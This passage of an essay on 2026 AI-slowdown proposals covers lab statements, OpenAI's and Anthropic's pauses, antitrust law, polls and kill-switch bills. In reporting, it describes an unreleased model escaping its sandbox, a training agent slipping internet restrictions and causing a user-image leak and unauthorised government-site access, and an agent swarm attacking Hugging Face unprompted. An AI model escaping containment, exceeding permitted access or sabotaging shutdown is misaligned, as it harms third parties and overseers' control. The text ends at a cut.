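The narrower request attracted people the 2023 letter had not. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building frontier models.

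| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | SiliconANGLE |
| 29 July | 1,224 | Mowshowitz |
| 2 August | 1,324 | Willison (2026) |

These totals are far smaller than the 2023 letter's 30,000, but only staff of a few companies were signing. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist (Jakub Pachocki), head of safety and chief research officer. Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment also signed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also noted that senior executives were among the signatories. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, was conspicuously absent.

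Support varied by company. On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn, a count that Mowshowitz quotes:

| Company | Signatures | Share of listed employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are weak evidence of how many employees were opposed, because many had probably not seen the statement on its first day and LinkedIn's counts are rough.

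Signatories also wanted different things from the tools. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, and wanted to be able to impose one at short notice. A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to resist a permanent pause. Both could sign because the statement left the decision for later. That made it popular, but it also means the 1,324 signatures don't show support for a pause or for any particular rate of growth.

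Nate Soares, who had signed the 2023 letter although he thought it too weak, called the new statement "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected mainly that it treated security measures and oversight as if they could contain a self-improving AI. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth accepting because it brought in so many senior people.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its own research on AI that improves itself, published a month earlier, showed the need for such tools. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might be accelerating so fast that the world would need to slow it. It had used almost the same phrase about limiting compute in February 2023. Three and a half years later, after training compute had grown roughly 50-fold, OpenAI still described the need to slow AI as a future possibility, but it now offered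 to help build the means to do so.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Axios described a growing consensus that the pace of AI development might soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

### OpenAI's pauses and Pachocki's essay

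OpenAI then slowed down on its own, at least for a while. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment used for testing. OpenAI later said that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, and had lost ground to competitors as a result. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the September stop to several incidents. In one, an agent training on search tasks found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

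These pauses support the sympathetic reading of OpenAI's 2023 position. The company had said it would slow down when the danger justified it, and it did stop. But it stopped after things had gone wrong, on its own judgement and for periods it chose. In the same few weeks, it also launched GPT-6 Astra, from its largest training run so far. Neither pause amounted to the agreement among leading developers that OpenAI had described in February 2023.

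Pachocki argued for wider restraint in an essay that *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted on 6 September. He believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

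Of all the 2026 positions, Pachocki's essay came closest to FLI's "That point is now", although he asked for less than a halt. A laboratory could follow his advice by scaling at any speed below the maximum. He wanted the slowdown to last until shared standards were adopted, which is a clearer condition than the letter's six months, but companies could still disagree about how much they needed to slow down.

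Three days later OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a policy statement by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026). Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, applied only to the few laboratories at the frontier. He also wanted international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop". He wrote that the industry should put safety standards first if it could not meet them without slowing the growth of capabilities. He also said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening, and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it could do so safely.

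In the statement, OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not adequately safeguard. It set no limit on the size of systems it could safeguard, or on compute, the quantity it had singled out in February 2023. Lehane did not specify a test that would trigger an industry-wide stop, though he said governments should develop shared ways to measure progress towards self-improvement.

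That week Altman considered going further and pausing voluntarily for safety, in coordination with rival laboratories. He discussed the idea at a staff meeting reported by Bloomberg, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Such a pause among leading companies was the first thing FLI had asked for. It might also have cost OpenAI less than usual. Demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT subscription, so it could have used chips freed from training to serve paying customers.

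### Amodei's plan of 12 September

Amodei had been one of the more prominent sceptics about slowing down. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple, and that if democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop.

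Eight months later, Amodei (2026) recommended the opposite in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet, using a persistent network of hijacked computers.

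His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government help for legal reasons.
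3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step of Amodei's plan would limit progress in capability, but the plan doesn't specify a rate, a compute threshold or a starting date. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he was not proposing a pause. His limit resembles the one on frontier capability that OpenAI's leaders had suggested in May 2023, which also didn't specify a unit or a number.

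The word "unchecked" may make the plan weaker than a growth cap. If progress counts as checked once evaluators confirm that a model is safe, a company with good safeguards could advance as fast as it liked. The plan would then slow only companies that had fallen behind on safety. That is a reasonable goal, but it would not guarantee society extra time.

### How much time could pacing buy?

Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, but his own argument about China makes this difficult. He wrote that a slowdown confined to democracies could not safely exceed the American lead, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. According to Parekh, he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months in his second essay. The AI Futures Project estimates it at four to eight months.

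The second step alone could therefore allow a slowdown of about a year at most, and only if the United States gave up its whole lead. To get two years, the United States would need an agreement with China or a way to widen the gap. Amodei wanted both, since he proposed international talks while keeping export controls on chips. He still had no answer to his January objection about enforcement, but he had decided that a limited slowdown was possible without one.

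He also explained why he had not supported slowing down in 2023, when he thought the idea "made little sense". He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time. He said models were then too weak to act as agents or to deceive people in any serious way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He considers current models a rich source of evidence.

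This is a good argument against expecting much alignment research from a six-month pause, although Kelsey Piper had thought GPT-4 capable enough for years of useful experiments. It is a weaker argument against the rest of FLI's agenda. Officials did not need a deceptive model to set up an auditing system, register large chip clusters or work out how rival countries could verify an agreement. Governments could have started on this work in 2023, with or without a halt. The statement Amodei signed in July 2026 said the world still lacked such tools.

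### The replies that weekend

Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded to Amodei's essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the details needed working through but that the direction was correct.

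Altman was the only one of the three to make a specific commitment in his reply. He said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Musk's endorsement was the most surprising, since his company had not joined the July statement. It also had a commercial side, as Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed, according to Parekh.

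Three of the four laboratories had therefore changed their positions considerably since 2023. Altman had said the letter lacked nuance, Pichai had wanted governments to act first, and Anthropic had not seen the point of it. Only Musk had asked for a halt in 2023, and he was now endorsing something milder.

Critics questioned the motives behind the essay. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise see the essay as an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning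 the race it now wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public.

In 2023 some people suspected that a pause would help companies behind the leader, while in 2026 the suspicion was that pacing would help the leader. Who gains depends on the rule. A limit that applies only at the frontier would let followers catch up, and so would a growth cap. Expensive audits for everyone, or restrictions on open models, would protect the companies already in front. Amodei's three steps do not settle who would gain, because they leave the companies to negotiate the standards. Sacks's test was simpler, and the companies could start meeting it immediately.

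### What the companies did next

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices from inside the company. Anthropic went further on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law, which Parekh summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to help improve its successors. They also could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

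He still rejected a halt for every company regardless of the evidence, calling stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". But two of his principles would let someone outside a company halt its training if its model failed a test, which is more than any developer had offered in 2023.

Anthropic also announced its own steps, which Amodei described as experiments, according to Parekh. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than a hundred technical staff to safety and security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that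 six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasted this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributed the difference to commercial pressure. A company acting alone does have reason to accept a shorter wait than it would under a law that also bound its competitors.

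The difference is large if it repeats with each generation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which overlaps with the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because staff and older models keep working during each wait. Lifland projected much shorter delays from the same measures.

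Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to Anthropic's larger strategy of staying at the front so that others will copy its safety practices. He argued that this pushes everyone towards superintelligence faster, and that the practices are far from adequate.

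OpenAI's main contribution after September was a unit of measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's internal perplexity scores, although this helped competitors see where it stood. He expected models to gain further transformative abilities as their log-perplexity, or average prediction error, fell to between 0.68 and 0.70. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a model at that level is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely next pieces of text.

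Pachocki's proposed shared limits would be a series of ceilings, and developers would lift each one after reaching a milestone, such as a replacement for the present practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This is closer to FLI's April 2023 demand that labs wait for safety protocols than to a yearly cap on growth. The limits would hardly slow anyone if researchers reached each milestone quickly, but failure to reach the first would permanently halt the kind of progress it covered.

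Companies would first have to agree on how to measure error. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more pieces, or tokens, than OpenAI does, which lowers its error per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their errors per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but it would not help outsiders check OpenAI's scores, which 凤凰网 notes come from the company's private code.

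Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the idea more broadly on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. Altman wanted "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and people became more capable. Companies would need suitable safeguards before each increase, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

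A limit that starts low and rises over time resembles a growth cap, but this one would rise only when people felt confident, whereas Nardo's would have risen every January regardless. The two executives gave no starting level and no way to measure intelligence relative to people. Lehane had asked for mandatory rules only twelve weeks earlier, but 凤凰网 notes that the executives did not mention government involvement or explain how anyone would enforce the limits.

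Google and SpaceXAI are not known to have delayed any training since their leaders endorsed pacing.

### A halt, slower growth or preparation?

The 2026 proposals can be sorted by which of the 2023 ideas they most resemble:

| Position in 2026 | What it would limit | Number given | Nearest 2023 idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing yet | None | Preparation for either |
| Pachocki's essay, September | Speed of scaling | None | Slower growth, starting now |
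| Lehane, September | Systems without adequate safeguards | None | Conditional halt, with preparation for a wider one |
| Amodei, September | Rate of progress in capability | None | Slower growth |
| Pachocki, November | Prediction error | 0.68 to 0.70 as a range to prepare for | Halt at a fixed level until a milestone |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Intelligence relative to people | None | Slower growth, without a schedule |
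| Amodei, November | Use of new models in AI research, and unsafe training | 60 to 90 days | Slower growth, with a conditional halt |

Developers had good technical reasons to leave compute out. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently. Anthropic's models support this point, since a cap on training runs would barely have delayed most of them.

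Leaving compute out also suits the companies. Under a compute limit, they would know today how large their next model could be, and an auditor could check their logs to see whether they had complied. Most of the limits in the table depend on judgements about safety or capability that nobody has yet made, so a company can endorse them without knowing whether they will ever restrict it. The main exception is the waiting period, since anyone can count the days, and it is also where Anthropic's practice fell furthest short of its chief executive's recommendation.

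The closest any developer has come to carrying out FLI's pause is stopping its own training. OpenAI did this after a series of incidents. Anthropic has planned a delay that it says was not prompted by any incident. The planned delay is about a quarter as long as the pause FLI requested, and Amodei has said he will extend it if the company's safety and security work is not good enough by January.

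## Why did neither idea become policy?

The United States and the European Union required developers to report large training runs but did not limit their size. The US rule, issued in October 2023, defined a large run by the number of operations used in training, and the EU adopted a similar rule the following year.

### What governments did instead

On 21 July 2023, four months after FLI's letter, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. The seven companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect model weights from theft. Several promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the text named GPT-4 as an example of an existing model. This was almost the same threshold as in FLI's letter, but a company that crossed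 it only had to test its model rather than pause training.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers training, or planning to train, a model with more than that had to tell the Commerce Department, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls the order "the first living example of a compute threshold".

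The order had little time to have an effect before Donald Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025. Its main threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, and by Epoch AI's estimates no model released before 2025 reached it. Grok-3, the first model clearly above the threshold, came out in February 2025.

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can change the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These are strong powers over what companies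 sell, but the act doesn't limit how large a model they may train.

California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill addressed part of the problem behind Nardo's inheritance rule, because fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. In 2025 the governor signed a narrower law, which uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

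### Why thresholds and company promises were easier

A government can set a reporting threshold without knowing what size of model is dangerous. If the threshold is too low, some harmless developers fill in forms, while a pause or cap set too low stops useful work, and the government has to defend that to everyone who loses by it. A threshold also needs no agreement with rival countries, because the companies it covers keep training. It takes only one decision, whereas a yearly cap on growth needs a starting level, a growth rate and an official willing to defend both whenever the cap stops someone. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends thresholds only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

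The article also recommends updating the threshold as methods improve. It cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. That amounts to four doublings in three years, so a training run just under 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 would match a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP using late-2023 methods. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If so, Biden's order would not have covered them even if Trump had kept it.

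The companies' own safety frameworks gave governments another reason to wait. They tie a pause to test results and missing safeguards rather than to a date or a size. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes three of them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its protections, and OpenAI and Meta later promised to halt or stop development in similar circumstances. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies told governments that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds the companies would choose themselves. Sanders's office complained in September 2026 that no company had taken meaningful steps to keep its promises. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused frontier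 training in August, though OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

### Competition with China

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Some developers' support also depends on what their competitors do. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. A month later, Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Both remarks appear in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

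Fear of China explains American policy in 2026 better than it explains the failure of the 2023 letter. The United States would have lost little of its lead in a six-month pause that ended on time. The worry that China would catch up was a much stronger objection to a growth cap lasting decades.

Competition with China also can't be the whole explanation, because the European Union had no leading laboratory to protect from Chinese rivals and still chose a compute threshold over a limit. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups trying to catch up with American companies. Governments that thought the draft act might hold their companies back were not going to propose a limit on compute, which would have been stricter.

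Amodei argues that rival powers should accept slower growth more easily than a halt. He writes that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and he compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. But he doesn't think an agreement to slow down would be easy. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. He thinks joint testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still.

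The missile comparison also has a weakness. A country that keeps a hundred missiles under a treaty still has its deterrent, whatever the other side does within the rules. In AI, a small lead in capability may grow if the leader uses its models to build better ones, so each side has more to fear from slight cheating. A growth cap is therefore more acceptable than a halt only if both sides can verify it fairly precisely, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

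### Commercial incentives

The companies had financial reasons to keep developing AI. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth depended on the same shares. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it worked on safety.

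This explains why no company paused alone, but it explains less well why governments did not make them all stop. Governments often regulate profitable industries, and Congress has been somewhat willing to impose costs on this one. In September 2026 the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill to make AI data centres pay for power grid upgrades (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). The same week, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

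Paying for power lines makes a company's growth more expensive, but a limit on training threatens the growth that investors have already paid for. A yearly cap is worse for companies in this respect than a six-month pause. Nardo's rate would stop nearly all growth in spending on the largest training runs. Investors can wait out six months, but they have much less reason to fund a company whose main expense may barely grow until 2050.

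By 2026, financial incentives no longer kept company leaders from asking for restraint, since the heads of the leading laboratories all endorsed slower development that September. They asked for it jointly so that none of them would lose customers to the others, but doing so created a legal problem.

### Antitrust law

Competition law forbids rivals to agree to hold back output. In the United States the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that jointly promised to improve their products more slowly might break that rule, even if they did so for safety. A growth cap is probably harder to defend legally than a pause, because a yearly allowance for each company's largest model looks a lot like a cartel's production quota. A pause could look like a boycott of the next generation of products.

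In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver. Governments would only have to permit the companies' safety talks, not join them. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the European Union cannot grant such a waiver. It abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and the only informal protection it has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. A waiver from Washington would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models.

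Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of some measures, such as letting evaluators into its offices, which OpenAI can do without asking a competitor. But a common rate of progress would require an agreement with Anthropic.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint about rivals behaving alike must also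 contain facts suggesting that they agreed to do so. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage executives from discussing a real agreement, because their messages to one another could be used as evidence against them.

Few specialists support Amodei's waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

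Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a voluntary agreement to pause or to cap compute growth, but it probably did little to stop one in 2023. Altman, Pichai and Horvitz gave other reasons for rejecting the letter, and the talks had not got far enough for lawyers to stop them. Antitrust law does not prevent a legislature from imposing a pause or a cap, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. FLI's fallback of a government moratorium would therefore have avoided the problem, but OpenAI's February 2023 request that the most advanced developers agree among themselves did not.

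### The missing verifier

In a September 2023 Future of Life Institute press release, Anthony Aguirre said of governments' control over AI, "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now." He was right about the United States, where no federal agency then had a list of the large clusters or of the models in training.

Five weeks later, Biden's order began to supply one. It also required reports from the owners of any large cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days and GPT-4's estimated total in about two and a half. The owners of nearly every American site that mattered would therefore have had to identify themselves. Their reports and the developers' own would have given a regulator most of the figures it needed to start a domestic growth cap, but not enough to catch a determined cheat.

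Trump ended that by revoking the order. So within the United States, the lack of a verifier resulted partly from the political choice not to regulate, and can't fully explain that choice. Between the United States and China, it is a separate obstacle, because neither government will take the other's word. The lack of a verifier blocked both ideas, and it would have remained a problem for longer under a growth cap than under a six-month pause.

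### Disagreement about the risk

FLI could not claim that AI researchers as a group wanted to slow down. The best evidence is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, conducted in autumn 2023, about half a year after the letter. One question asked some of the participants what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

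| Preferred pace | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| The current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

AI researchers disagreed about whether slower progress was desirable. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster. The question assumed that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so the disagreement can't be explained by the worry that a rival would race ahead. An official seeking expert advice in 2023 would have found support for both views.

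Among those who wanted slower progress, six times as many chose "somewhat slower" as "much slower". A growth cap sounds more like the first answer and a pause more like the second, so the cap may have had more potential support in the field, even though the pause got more attention. However, the question didn't mention compute or any particular policy, and Nardo's cap would have felt much more than "somewhat" slower to anyone training large models.

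Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many evidently preferred not to slow down even though they thought the danger was serious.

American politicians have been just as divided. On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His tone had softened since September, but his position on binding limits had moved much less, and a president can veto a bill that imposes them.

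### What the public wanted

Voters were more favourable than the researchers or the politicians. On 3 April, twelve days after the letter's date, YouGov (2023) asked about a pause. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports another poll on the subject from the same year. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that the polling centre AP-NORC asked in late September 2026 whether AI was moving too fast in general, a question neither of the other organisations had asked.

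| Poll | US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 | Support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" | 69% support, 13% oppose, 18% unsure |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on some types of AI development | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about a quarter the right pace |

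YouGov's figure is probably too high. YouGov first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter about "profound risks to society and humanity", and didn't mention anyone who disagreed. When it later tried three versions of the question on separate groups, support was lowest for the one without an introduction. Rethink Priorities let people say they were neutral, and a fifth did. Even so, twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it.

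A lack of public support therefore doesn't explain why neither idea became law. In the 2026 poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats agreed that AI was developing too quickly. Ortutay and Sanders add that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Trump's main argument against slowing down is competition with China, which many voters rank well below the danger of losing control of AI, a danger he dismisses.

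But the polls don't show how much people's preference would affect their votes. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. A politician who took up the cause could not count on it to win many votes. The phrase "some kinds of AI development" is also vague, so each person can imagine halting the kind they dislike.

None of these polls asked about a yearly limit. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, came closest. Its headline finding was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That fits a growth cap better than a pause, but respondents may equally have had in mind slower product releases, fewer data centres or more careful companies.

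### Bills on switching AI off

Congress had several draft laws to choose from in 2026, though a lack of them may have been the problem in 2023. The one with the most bipartisan support would let the government throttle or shut down a dangerous AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and earned their company at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system and report certain incidents within 15 days. These include the system sabotaging an order to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage in ways its developer did not intend. The Department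 of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, up to shutting the system down. The company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

The actions listed in the bill apply to systems already running. A company under an order might have to switch off its chatbot but could keep training the next one. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have covered that attack, even though the attack was the best argument for it.

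If cloud prices follow chip prices, the $100 million that sets the bill's cost threshold will buy about 49% more computing every year, so the training compute needed to fall under the bill would rise at close to the 58% a year in Nardo's formula. This is the closest the bill comes to setting a growth rate, but the threshold determines which companies need a switch, and a company could exceed it by any amount. Moran made the bill's purpose clear in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

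Even this bill was still in committee in late November, though House Democrats had elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post and he wanted to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

A milder proposal failed in the Senate. John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed that developers install a kill switch and control it themselves. He thought nothing stronger was possible. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports him saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably until the next Congress. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse.

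Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, refused. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul's concern about the wording was reasonable, since an open-ended mandate could cover much ordinary software, but the limits of $100 million and $500 million in the House bill largely address that concern.

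Other bills have stalled over whether federal rules should replace state ones, a question unrelated to the speed of AI development. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits and incident reports, would originally have barred states from adding substantial duties of their own. One of its sponsors proposed in November to let states keep stronger protections. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from setting stricter rules.

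Congress has so far failed to pass AI bills that wouldn't slow anyone down, so objections to slowing down can't be the only reason it hasn't passed stricter ones, such as a six-month pause or a yearly cap on compute growth.

### Bills for a halt

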